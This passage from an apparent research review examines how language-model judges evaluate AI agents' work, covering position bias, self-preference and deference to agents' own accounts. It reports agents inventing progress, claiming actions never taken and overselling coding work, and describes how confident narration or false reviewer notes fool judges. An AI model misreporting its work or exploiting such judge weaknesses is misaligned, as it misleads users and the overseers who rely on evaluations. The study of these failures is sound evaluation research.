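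A small judge (Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters) that read only the request and the final reply flagged 45% of the 175 faulty versions, but it also flagged 33% of the correct runs. When Mohammadi compared the faulty versions with the correct runs they came from, the judge flagged the faulty ones only 4.8 percentage points more often. It would have flagged most of the faulty versions it caught even without the fault.

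The same model did far better when it saw every step and had to check each one against the written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, including 125 that also left the outcome correct, and it flagged none of the 100 correct runs. So even a small judge can find faults that a state check can't, at least when the procedure is short and the fault is visible in the steps.

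The judge rarely detected invented promises, though. It caught a false offer of a voucher all eight times, but the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In one of the runs it missed, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a linked subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned one. A state check would also miss this, because it doesn't examine the reply.

Planted faults may also be easier to detect than real ones. When a language model replaced the script, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs in 60, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13. In most of the runs it missed, the agent only looked up the order and wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution.

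Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found that language model judges and rule-based checks can each catch some faults that the other misses. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in runs from MedAgentBench, where agents look up patients' records and order tests or medication. In 38 of these runs, the agent placed an order without a required laboratory check, and the benchmark's own grader passed all 38. Judges combined with a stricter rule-based checker that could read the full patient record caught 97% of all the planted faults. The checker's rules cover many of the errors Ghafouri planted, so the combination would probably catch a smaller share of unanticipated errors.

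## What judges notice when one thing is altered

Mohammadi and Ghafouri planted a fault in an otherwise unchanged run, which is one form of a more general experiment. A researcher takes something a judge has scored, changes only one feature and asks for a new verdict. In the airline case, the researcher could change the booking date in a tool result from last week to this morning. The policy would then allow the cancellation, so the verdict should change from fail to pass. If the researcher changed only the customer's name, the verdict should stay the same. A researcher can also rewrite an agent's reasoning and leave its actions unchanged.

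A judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons, and changing one thing in the text it scores helps to show what its verdicts depend on. Most of these experiments use chatbot answers or single sentences, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistake judges make than of how often a judge would make them on an agent's trajectory.

### Order and length

The simplest change is to swap the order in which a judge sees two answers. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of very similar answers, and GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases. An early Claude model did so in only 24%, and in 75% it chose whichever answer came first. Much of this apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the label "Assistant A", which the first answer always carried. When the researchers renamed the assistants, the same model favoured the first answer in 11% of cases and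 the second in 29%.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used paired answers from MT-Bench, which consists of chat questions; JudgeBench, which labels the objectively correct answer; and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

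Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the first answer's win rate is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. By that definition, Qwen's published score of 0.192 would mean that one position won 69% of the time. But Qwen's verdict changed with the order in only 18.9% of pairs. Even if every change favoured the same position, that position would win only about 59% of the time. The published score may instead be the gap between the two positions' win rates, which would be about 0.19, or ties may have affected it. Qwen is clearly biased, but perhaps only half as much as the score implies under the stated definition.

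Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest position bias, at 0.192 and 0.125, but they were also the most repeatable judges. When Norman and colleagues reran the same comparisons, their test-retest reliability was 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts. These results are compatible, although the researchers call them a paradox, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

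Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its position bias is low. GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed in 13.7% of pairs when the order was swapped, but its position bias was only 0.013 because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some of those changes were probably random, as this judge was also among the least repeatable.

Order usually mattered more when the answers were harder to judge. The average share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o mini it rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that had it, so those models might do better in normal use.

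Position bias matters when a developer asks a judge which of two runs is better, but most judges of agents score one run at a time. To correct for the bias, Zheng and colleagues ask in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts differ, which doubles the number of judge calls. Norman and colleagues include this order swap in their short protocol for validating a judge.

Zheng and colleagues also tested length by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list, which made each answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

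Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. But the answers they used differed in quality as well as length, so this is weaker evidence than a padding test would be.

### How much of the kappa gap comes from ties

Norman and colleagues also claim that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 33 to 41 percentage points. On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's votes 83% of the time on average, but their average kappa was 0.44.

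Correcting for chance can't produce a gap that large by itself. If two answers are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, a gap of 15 points. Norman and colleagues explain the larger gap by saying that MT-Bench has three balanced labels (first answer, second answer and tie), which puts chance agreement at about a third. But that would shrink the gap, because 85% would then give a kappa of about 0.78.

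Ties explain the rest, because the raw agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. Counts in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) imply that about 23% of MT-Bench's human votes are ties. Model judges seldom call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a similar comparison of chat answers, GPT-4.1 called a tie for only 4.25% of single-turn queries.

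People call 23% of pairs ties and choose each answer 38.5% of the time. Suppose a judge never calls a tie, chooses each answer half the time, and matches people on 83% of the pairs where they chose an answer. It then agrees with people on 0.77 × 0.83, or about 64%, of all pairs. These choice rates give a chance agreement of 38.5%, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385), or about 0.41, close to the observed average of 0.44.

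| Measure on MT-Bench | Ties | Average judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Left out | 83% |
| Kappa, estimated for a two-way choice | Left out | 0.66 |
| Kappa, as published | Included | 0.44 |

By this estimate, about 17 points of the 39-point average gap come from correcting for chance and about 22 from ties. RewardBench has no ties, and its average gap was only about 10 points. Ties are also hard for people. In Zheng and colleagues' data, including ties lowered agreement between GPT-4 and people from 85% to 66%, and agreement between people from 81% to 63%.

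The 33 to 41 points therefore don't apply to a judge that passes or fails an agent's run, because that judge never has to recognize a tie.

Norman and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks is more useful to people who evaluate agents. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people vote for the answer they prefer, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct. The judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Deciding whether an agent completed a task is more like the JudgeBench problem, so a developer who chose a judge by its MT-Bench score could easily choose a poor one.

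### Holding still and moving

Swapping and padding test whether a verdict stays the same when it should. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must also change its verdict when an edit changes the quality it is supposed to measure. They define two probabilities:

S = P(verdict stays the same, given an edit that leaves the quality unchanged)

R = P(verdict changes, given an edit that changes the quality)

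Chen and colleagues report a judge's invariance (S) and sensitivity (R) separately because a judge can score perfectly on one and fail the other completely. A judge that passes everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both are useless, but averaging S and R would give each a score of 0.5.

One study tested seven judges on whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits widened the claim, such as from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, the level of formality or the order of clauses.

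One language model wrote the edits and a second, from a different family, checked them. Three annotators then compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate a claim and 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. Chen and colleagues dropped two kinds of harmless edit, both of which added length, because the annotators couldn't agree whether these edits changed the claim.

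The judges graded each sentence, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, at 0.90 or higher. S averaged 0.945, partly because of how they chose the cut-offs. R, the share of exaggerations that changed the verdict, averaged 0.319. The main finding is that, at this level of stability, the judges missed about two-thirds of the exaggerations. They weren't guessing, though, since exaggerations changed their verdicts about six times as often as harmless edits did.

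Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges detected claims that had been widened 38% of the time, claims that had been made more certain 26% of the time, and deleted hedges 21% of the time. This result may be relevant to agents' closing messages, because an agent exaggerates in a similar way when it writes "I have refunded you" after only requesting a refund.

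Most of the judges were small models, and a judge could have noticed an edit without changing its grade enough to cross the cut-off. Some grades were also unstable, with Claude Haiku 4.5 repeating its grade only 41% of the time when it graded the same item again. The paper's abstract reports an effect of prompting for accuracy, but Chen and colleagues say in the results section that they haven't measured it.

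A judge can be highly sensitive to faults in agent runs. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught all 200 planted faults that left the agent's reply unchanged and flagged none of the correct runs. It could compare each step with a written procedure, whereas Chen and colleagues' judges had to decide how strong a claim the evidence justified.

### Making an agent worse on purpose

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) altered the agent itself. They ran 12 versions of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks, which gave 720 conversations with simulated customers. The versions differed only in settings such as the maximum number of steps or the length of each reply.

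The average score from the benchmark's own checks fell from 0.66 for the best group of versions to 0.05 for the worst. The score from a judge that read the whole transcript, with instructions to put policy and task completion first, fell from 0.54 to 0.21, which was still too high for the worst versions. When another prompt asked the judge to rate the conversation as a customer would, without seeing the task or the tool calls, the rating hardly changed between the two groups.

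Human ratings of customer satisfaction didn't track task success either. Three annotators rated 150 conversations, and the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of those they rated as satisfactory, almost the same as in the whole sample (57.3%). The judges' ratings closely followed the annotators', with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). A developer who validated a satisfaction judge against these annotators would therefore conclude that it worked well, but would learn almost nothing about whether the agent completed the task.

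What the judge was told and shown made a large difference. In a larger set of conversations, agents failed the task 40% of the time, but they failed in only 20% of the conversations that the judge with the full transcript rated highly. This is direct evidence about agents, and it supports giving the judge the tool calls and telling it to assess completion.

### Labels that surface form can predict

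Agreement with human labels is weak evidence of a judge's quality if a much simpler method can also predict those labels. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. They then tested whether the classifiers could pick the preferred answer in each pair, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Label set | Source of the labels | Correct from surface form alone |
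|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Each answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Each answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Each answer's role in the pair | 54.7% |

The abstract gives this range, 55% to 67%, for five public sets, but only these four contain pairs. RewardBench's builders tried to remove the advantage of longer answers but reversed it, so the shorter answer is now preferred in 59.7% of pairs.

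On MT-Bench, 67.4% is more than halfway from guessing to the 81% agreement between people. Length or punctuation may not have swayed the voters, since better models may write longer answers, and strings of characters may reveal which model wrote an answer. But a judge could still get part of its agreement with people from such features, without assessing what the answers say.

This result makes Norman and colleagues' length correlations hard to believe. Their judges agreed with the MT-Bench votes 83% of the time. If length helps predict those votes, it should also help predict the judges' verdicts, even if the judges have no bias towards length. The two presentation orders may have cancelled out in the calculation. Repeating the padding test with current judges would settle the question.

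Surface features can also make a judge of agents look better than it is. On Bodhwani and colleagues' 12 versions of one agent, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with true success, but simply checking whether the conversation had reached its end gave 0.87. Many of the failures were conversations that a limit had cut short, which makes the judge's 0.80 less impressive. On 25 agents that differed in more natural ways, the simple check's correlation fell to 0.51, while the best judge reached 0.94. This result is much better evidence that the judge was assessing the agents' work.

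### When a reported error counts as an error

A judge can also react to a change that shouldn't matter. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three agents planning a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each saw everything the other two wrote. The judge, GPT-4o mini, compared the agents' outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement that contradicted one.

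When the agents shared messages, the average share of flagged facts rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. Rodrigues first took this to mean that the error was spreading from one agent to the others, but the judge had also flagged agents that noticed the error. If a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge counted the mention of Lisbon as a hallucination.

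Rodrigues then had three other models relabel 1,832 outputs to distinguish wrong values that an agent stated as its own from wrong values that it attributed to another source.

| What counts as an error | Effect of sharing messages, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any contradiction (original judge) | +26.5 |
| Any wrong value (new judges) | +20.0 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | +22.0 |
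| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | −2.1 |

The last effect isn't distinguishable from zero. In the message-sharing trials, the planner and the adviser produced 50 of the outputs that the new judges labelled. The agent attributed the wrong destination to someone else in 49 of these and gave the correct destination in the other.

Mentions alone could have such a large effect because the planner and adviser wrote five of every eight outputs scored, and the wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the city and the airport. If each of their outputs mentioned both errors, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 20.8 points. Rodrigues measured a rise of 20.4 points from these mentions.

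In Chen and colleagues' terms, the judge failed on invariance, because reporting someone else's mistake doesn't make an agent's own work worse. Averaging over more trials wouldn't have helped, since the false flags were much more common when agents could see each other's mistakes. The same fault could lead a judge to penalise a customer-service agent for writing "you say you booked today, but our record shows last week", which would favour agents that hide conflicting information.

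No person has checked the relabelling, and only ten trials had shared messages. In a later experiment with 40 trials per condition, the effect on errors that agents stated as their own was −5.1 points when two Claude judges had to agree and +1.6 when either was enough. There is strong evidence that mentions inflated the original score, but sharing messages may still have spread a few errors.

### Whether judges favour models like themselves

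According to the shared-training objection, a judge is a poor check on an agent that learned from similar text. One version of the objection is that judges prefer output that resembles their own. Zheng and colleagues found early signs of this, though they thought they had too little data to draw a conclusion. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and the early Claude model gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers.

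*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews the research that followed. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models can recognise their own text and tend to favour it. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues linked self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. This suggests a judge may favour familiar wording whoever wrote it. If so, choosing a judge from a different company would help only if different wording were familiar to that judge.

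A judge may score its own output highly because the output is good, so researchers can check for bias by comparing its rating with other judges' ratings of the same output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with answers to medical questions from eight models. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

Judges don't always favour their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8 points.

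*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style from the comparison. Ten models judged selections of story requirements from a shared list, so the selections contained no writing by the models being judged. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even if the label was false, while labelling it as another model's lowered the score.

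This suggests that self-preference depends heavily on wording and apparent authorship. If so, it should matter less when a judge checks database changes than when it reads an agent's messages or reasoning. Removing the agent's name from the transcript is an easy precaution.

Two studies from 2026 found the same bias in judges of agents. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, four judges scored conversations for how well agents handled customers' complaints. Every judge favored its own model family most, though GPT-5's bias was the smallest. Scoring how well an agent handled a complaint leaves more room for taste than checking whether it issued a refund.

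Bodhwani and colleagues used a more objective standard, τ²-Bench, which checks what the agent did. They compared the scores that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave to 25 agents built on models from six companies. Opus gave higher scores overall, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents, on a seven-point scale. Some of that 0.75 could come from GPT-5.5 favouring OpenAI's agents, since the figure only compares one judge with the other.

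The bias barely affected the overall ranking. Opus's ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from the benchmark's checks. The simulated customer was also a Claude model, but the correlation was still 0.93 when GPT-5.4 played the customer. However, these agents differed greatly in ability. A bonus of 0.75 points could easily determine which of two similar agents scores higher, or put a weak one above a fixed pass mark.

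Judges can also favour another company's model if it was trained on text written by a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found this bias when it tested "student" models trained on a larger model's text. The bias was stronger on subjective questions and when the students were small. The experiments didn't use agent trajectories, but an agent trained on a stronger model's recorded runs could benefit in the same way, so a team needs to know where an agent's training data came from as well as who built it.

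### Whether judges miss the agent's own mistakes

The shared-training objection is partly that judges favour familiar output. The more serious claim is that a judge will overlook an agent's mistakes because it would make the same ones. *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2025 finding that judges favour models that behave like them. This is consistent with the more serious claim, but a judge could favour such a model for its style and still notice its mistakes.

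A judge can also appear to share a model's mistake because it copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, wrong answers misled GPT-4 even on problems it could solve alone. When told to solve each problem before grading, it often repeated the exact mistake in the answer it was given.

The closest evidence on agents comes from pairs with similar success rates. When the measured rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, Bodhwani and colleagues' main judge preferred the less successful agent 31% of the time, compared with under 1% when the rates were far apart. Averaging four judges from Anthropic and OpenAI left the error rate at 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong.

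Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could chance. With roughly 150 runs per agent, two equally good agents could easily differ by five points in measured success. In some of these pairs, all four judges may have been right about which agent was better, and the measured success rates may have been wrong. When Bodhwani and colleagues declined to rank pairs whose scores were too close to distinguish from noise, the error rate on the remaining pairs fell to 14.8%, so noise probably explains some of the errors.

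A direct test would compare the judge's false-pass rates for agents from its own family and from other families, using runs that a state check or a careful reviewer had already marked as failures. The 0.75-point bonus can't be used to measure this difference, because it combines successful and failed runs. The objection would be much stronger if the judge gave the extra points to failed runs, since extra points given mostly to successful runs would cause few false passes.

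## Sycophancy: whether a judge accepts the agent's own account

Suppose the agent in the airline case tells the customer, "You booked this morning, so I can cancel this for you", although the tool result above that message shows a booking from last week. A judge will fail this run only if it checks the message against the tool result instead of taking the agent's word. Advani found that judges scored runs with confident language as closer to complete, which suggests that they do take the agent's word. Researchers often call this sycophancy, but they also use the term for other behaviours that may have different causes.

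### Deference to users, agents and prompts

Most sycophancy research concerns a chatbot and its user. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, in which the user states a belief and researchers check whether the model gives up a correct answer to match it. The paper also tests for subtler kinds of sycophancy by presenting 11 models with both sides of a moral conflict. In 48% of cases, the models told both the wronged person and the person at fault that they weren't in the wrong.

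*Jagged Judges* (2026) points out that most sycophancy research studies models as assistants. Those results may not apply to a judge of agents, which usually has no user stating an opinion. The judge instead reads the agent's account of its own work, and it defers to the agent if it accepts claims that the rest of the record contradicts. A judge can also change its verdict because of how its prompt frames the job, for example if the prompt mentions what will happen to a low-scoring agent or includes another reviewer's opinion.

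In the airline case, the agent defers to the user if it gives in when the customer insists the booking is new. The judge defers to the agent if it believes the agent's false statement about the booking date. A judge that passes the run because the judge's own prompt threatens the agent with shutdown is responding to the prompt's framing.

This research also relies on judges for much of its measurement, so the measured size of an effect can depend on the judge. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far models defer to users' beliefs. Its rankings of models stayed stable when the judge changed, but on one type of task, GPT-5.4-mini as the judge scored every model 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did.

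### Changing only the agent's reasoning

Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Judge*, directly tested whether judges defer to an agent's own account. They first compared two web agents built on GPT-5 mini, one instructed to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two agents succeeded about equally often on 50 live tasks, but two judges, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, respectively. An instruction was enough to make the agent report this way, and training against a judge might teach the same habit.

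Confidence probably explains only part of those gaps. In the researchers' later tests, GPT-4o using ordinary reasoning passed 29% of failed runs and 92% of successful ones. If an agent succeeded on 40% of tasks, those rates alone would make its judged success rate 14 points too high. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions could also have changed what the agents did.

Their main experiment avoids both problems. They took 800 recorded runs on 659 web tasks and had a language model rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step. The judges still saw the original actions and screenshots. Two kinds of rewriting changed only the style, making the agent sound more competent or more reflective. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems, or redefining the task to fit what the agent had done.

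In one run, the agent had to book a hotel from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from fail to pass after the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that it had selected the right date, although the record still included the wrong click.

The table gives the nine judges' error rates before any rewriting.

| Judge | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
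| o4-mini | 6% | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 31% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 36% | 8% |
| Pixtral | 42% | 9% |

Invented progress raised the false-pass rate the most on average. The increase was about 36 points for Pixtral, 27 for GPT-4o and 7.5 for both Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. GLM-4.1V and Qwen2.5-VL passed more than half of the failed runs when the agent's account included invented progress. Making the agent sound more competent typically added 5 to 10 points, and making it sound reflective added less.

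The abstract's statement that false-pass rates rise "by up to 90%" refers to a relative increase. GPT-4o's rate rose from 29.2% to about 56.5%, an increase of 27.3 points or 94%. The largest relative increase in the text is o4-mini's 117%, but its initial rate was so low that it still passed only about 14% of failed runs.

GPT-4o's published rates imply that its verdict changed from fail to pass on about 30% of the failed runs and from pass to fail on only about 2%, a difference that random variation can't explain. Poor reading of screenshots explains at most part of the result, because invented progress still added 17.5 points when GPT-4o read text captions instead.

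The labels are a weaker part of the study. GPT-5 labeled 500 of the 800 runs, after matching one person's labels perfectly on 50 tasks. However, the precision and recall published for that check imply that only two or four of the 50 runs were successes, compared with about 55% of the full set. GPT-5 mini may also look more accurate than it is if it makes the same mistakes as GPT-5. These problems affect the error rates more than the main finding, because rewriting the reasoning can't change whether a run succeeded.

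### What the defences cost

When Khalifa and colleagues warned the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning, invented progress raised the false-pass rates of Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini by 3 points instead of 7.5. The increase fell from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral. A rubric of key points, as in WebJudge, helped some judges but less consistently than the warning. Taking a majority of 32 votes instead of 4 reduced GPT-4o's relative increase only from about 93% to 84%, because most of these mistakes were systematic.

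Removing the agent's reasoning eliminates the problem but makes judges miss more real successes, perhaps because actions such as clicking on a numbered button are hard to interpret without an explanation. It lowered the share of successes that o4-mini recognised by about 13 percentage points, more than the 7.5 points that invented progress added to its false-pass rate. Strong warnings had a similar drawback. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that these defences mostly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

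Whether it is worth removing the agents' reasoning depends on how honestly they report their progress. If one agent invented progress and its rivals didn't, GPT-4o would give it an unearned lead of about 14 points when all of them truly succeeded 50% of the time. This is another source of the false gaps described earlier. If all the agents report honestly, removing their reasoning would only make the judge miss successes.

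### Tests of newer judges

All nine of those judges date from 2024 or 2025. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash as well as GPT-5 mini. The judges read a software issue and an agent's patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. For 21 agents and 100 tasks, Li compared verdicts with and without the agent's own final message, with a placebo text as a control. The message had almost no effect on false passes. The largest increase was 0.40 points, and none was statistically significant.

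The same judges were still poor at rejecting bad patches. When they saw only the issue and the patch, GPT-6 Sol had a median false-pass rate of 40% across 35 agents, and the other two judges had a median of 66%. A judge can therefore be far too lenient without being swayed by what the agent wrote about its work.

Li's result doesn't contradict that of Khalifa and colleagues, because the final messages Li used were the agents' own and hadn't been rewritten to mislead. A patch also shows exactly what the agent changed, whereas the evidence in a web run is spread over many screenshots. Ordinary closing messages may do little harm when the judge can read the finished work, even if invented progress at every step would still mislead it.

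Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a false note to the judge's prompt from a supposed expert who had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. Even a hedged remark from someone who said they had only skimmed the run overturned about 10%.

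Giving some weight to an expert's opinion is reasonable, and the judges weren't following the note blindly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up a correct verdict 18% of the time after a false note, but corrected a wrong verdict 30% of the time after a true one. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut these rates to 5% and 12%. That is a 72% drop in harmful changes and a 60% drop in helpful ones, so the line looks worth adding, though Brown and colleagues stress that helpful changes fell further in percentage points.

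The note came from a supposed reviewer, so this experiment mainly tests deference to the prompt. When Brown and colleagues instead presented the note as part of the agent's trajectory, it had roughly half the effect. Neither they nor Li rewrote the agents' reasoning, so it is still uncertain how much invented claims of progress would mislead a judge from 2026.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

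*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied what judges were told about the consequences of their scores. Three open-weight judges rated 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Each judge rated every response under four prompts: a neutral one, one warning that low scores would lead to retraining, one warning that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and one promising that high scores would lead to wide deployment. This produced 18,240 judgments.

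The largest shift the paper highlights is 9.8 points. A DeepSeek-R1 model rated 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe with the neutral prompt but only 23.3% with the prompt that promised deployment. The abstract links this shift to retraining and shutdown, but with the same judge and responses, the threat of retraining lowered the rate by 7.1 points and the threat of shutdown by 2.3.

The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two safety benchmarks, but their detailed results imply averages of 0.3 to 2.7 points, or about 1.6 overall. Of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 didn't change. Some of the lenient shifts were improvements because they removed false alarms about safe responses.

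The study did not test a control prompt with an equally long but irrelevant passage, so some of the shift could come from the added length. It also compared all three altered prompts with the same neutral verdicts, so any random error in those verdicts would affect every comparison. Some evidence suggests that mentioning consequences can make a judge more lenient, but the size of the effect on agent runs is unknown. Developers can avoid the risk by leaving the consequences out of the prompt.

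A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so a developer who checked the judge's explanations would have found no sign of the influence.

### Deference or missing evidence

Training could be a common cause of these behaviours. Cheng and colleagues found that the human preference data used to train chatbots rewards sycophantic answers. A model that learned to agree with people might also agree with an agent, or avoid giving it a score that would harm it. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, because even the promise of deployment made their judges more lenient on average.

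General agreeableness or kindness doesn't explain all the results, though. In four of Brown and colleagues' five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. A judge biased towards lenient verdicts should have shown the opposite pattern. The weaker effect of a note inside the trajectory also suggests that judges treat their instructions differently from what an agent writes. None of these studies measured all three behaviours in the same models, so they can't show whether the judges that give in to users most often also accept agents' accounts most often.

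A simpler explanation for many false passes may be that the judge lacks the evidence to check the agent's claim. Mohammadi's small judge did badly when it saw only the request and the reply, but far better when it checked every step. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that studies of judge bias have usually varied the judge and not the evidence it sees, so missing evidence could still explain many published error rates.

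*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested a strong judge that saw the full text of an agent's files but not the measured results of the agent's changes. Although the judge had instructions to reject changes by default, it accepted 40% of those that made things worse and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. In one case it approved a cleaner page design that reduced the share of visitors who took the intended action. The experiment was small, but more scepticism would not have told the judge how visitors would react.

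Missing evidence could also explain Li's result, since the judges couldn't run the tests and often passed bad patches even without reading the agent's message. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents tools as a remedy, because a judge that only reads what it receives can't obtain missing evidence.

But missing evidence can't explain why a judge changes a correct verdict when only the narration changes. It also can't explain most of the failures that Brown and colleagues found in Claude judges. In 67% to 75% of the verdicts that a false note overturned, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the failures, and one of those models was also one of the judges. Open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

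Each explanation is therefore likely to be right in some cases. In the airline case, a judge that never sees the booking date needs access to the reservation. If the judge sees the date but still accepts the agent's account, it needs a procedure that makes it compare the two. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses such a comparison to check agents' claims to have read files in full. A program records which files reached the agent, and the judge compares that record with the agent's report, so it does not have to reconstruct the facts from a long transcript.

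### How often agents oversell their work

A judge that accepts agents' own accounts does more harm if agents often exaggerate. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Most came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers working with agents, and the rest from Transluce's own work. The paper counted an agent as overselling its work if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript showed.

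| Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (4,788) | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own (3,627) | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 34.7% counts every session with at least one unsupported claim, even if the claim concerned a minor point or the agent corrected it later, so it doesn't mean that a third of these agents' statements were false. Severe cases involved serious consequences or blatant conduct. In one, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers, and the agent recorded product decisions that the user had never made.

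Transluce's conclusion gives the severe rate as 1.8% of "these transcripts", but that is the rate for SWE-chat alone. The severe rate across both sources was about 1.1%. The two sources differ so much that neither figure is a good estimate for coding agents in general.

Claude Opus 5 made these judgments with a detailed rubric. Transluce ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, checked severe cases by hand, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set and revised the rubric's wording. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could reject it, and Transluce reviewed the disagreements. This process should have removed many false alarms among the severe cases. The other cases, which make up nearly all of the 34.7%, got less scrutiny. Transluce gives no false-alarm or miss rates for either group.

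The judge also came from the same family as most of the agents. At least 95% of the SWE-chat sessions scored for overselling used Claude models, so a bias towards its own family could have made the judge miss some cases. Transluce adds that misleading omissions by agents were harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge had to notice what was missing from the whole transcript.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), a much smaller study, also found that agents overstated their work. Four of the ten code fixes they had announced failed verification, though with only ten fixes the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Research write-ups could mislead a judge in the same way. If an agent tried to invent a training method as good as a known one, achieved only a small part of the known method's gain and reported a success, a judge that read only the write-up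 would think the result was better than it was.

### Why rare behaviour is hard to count

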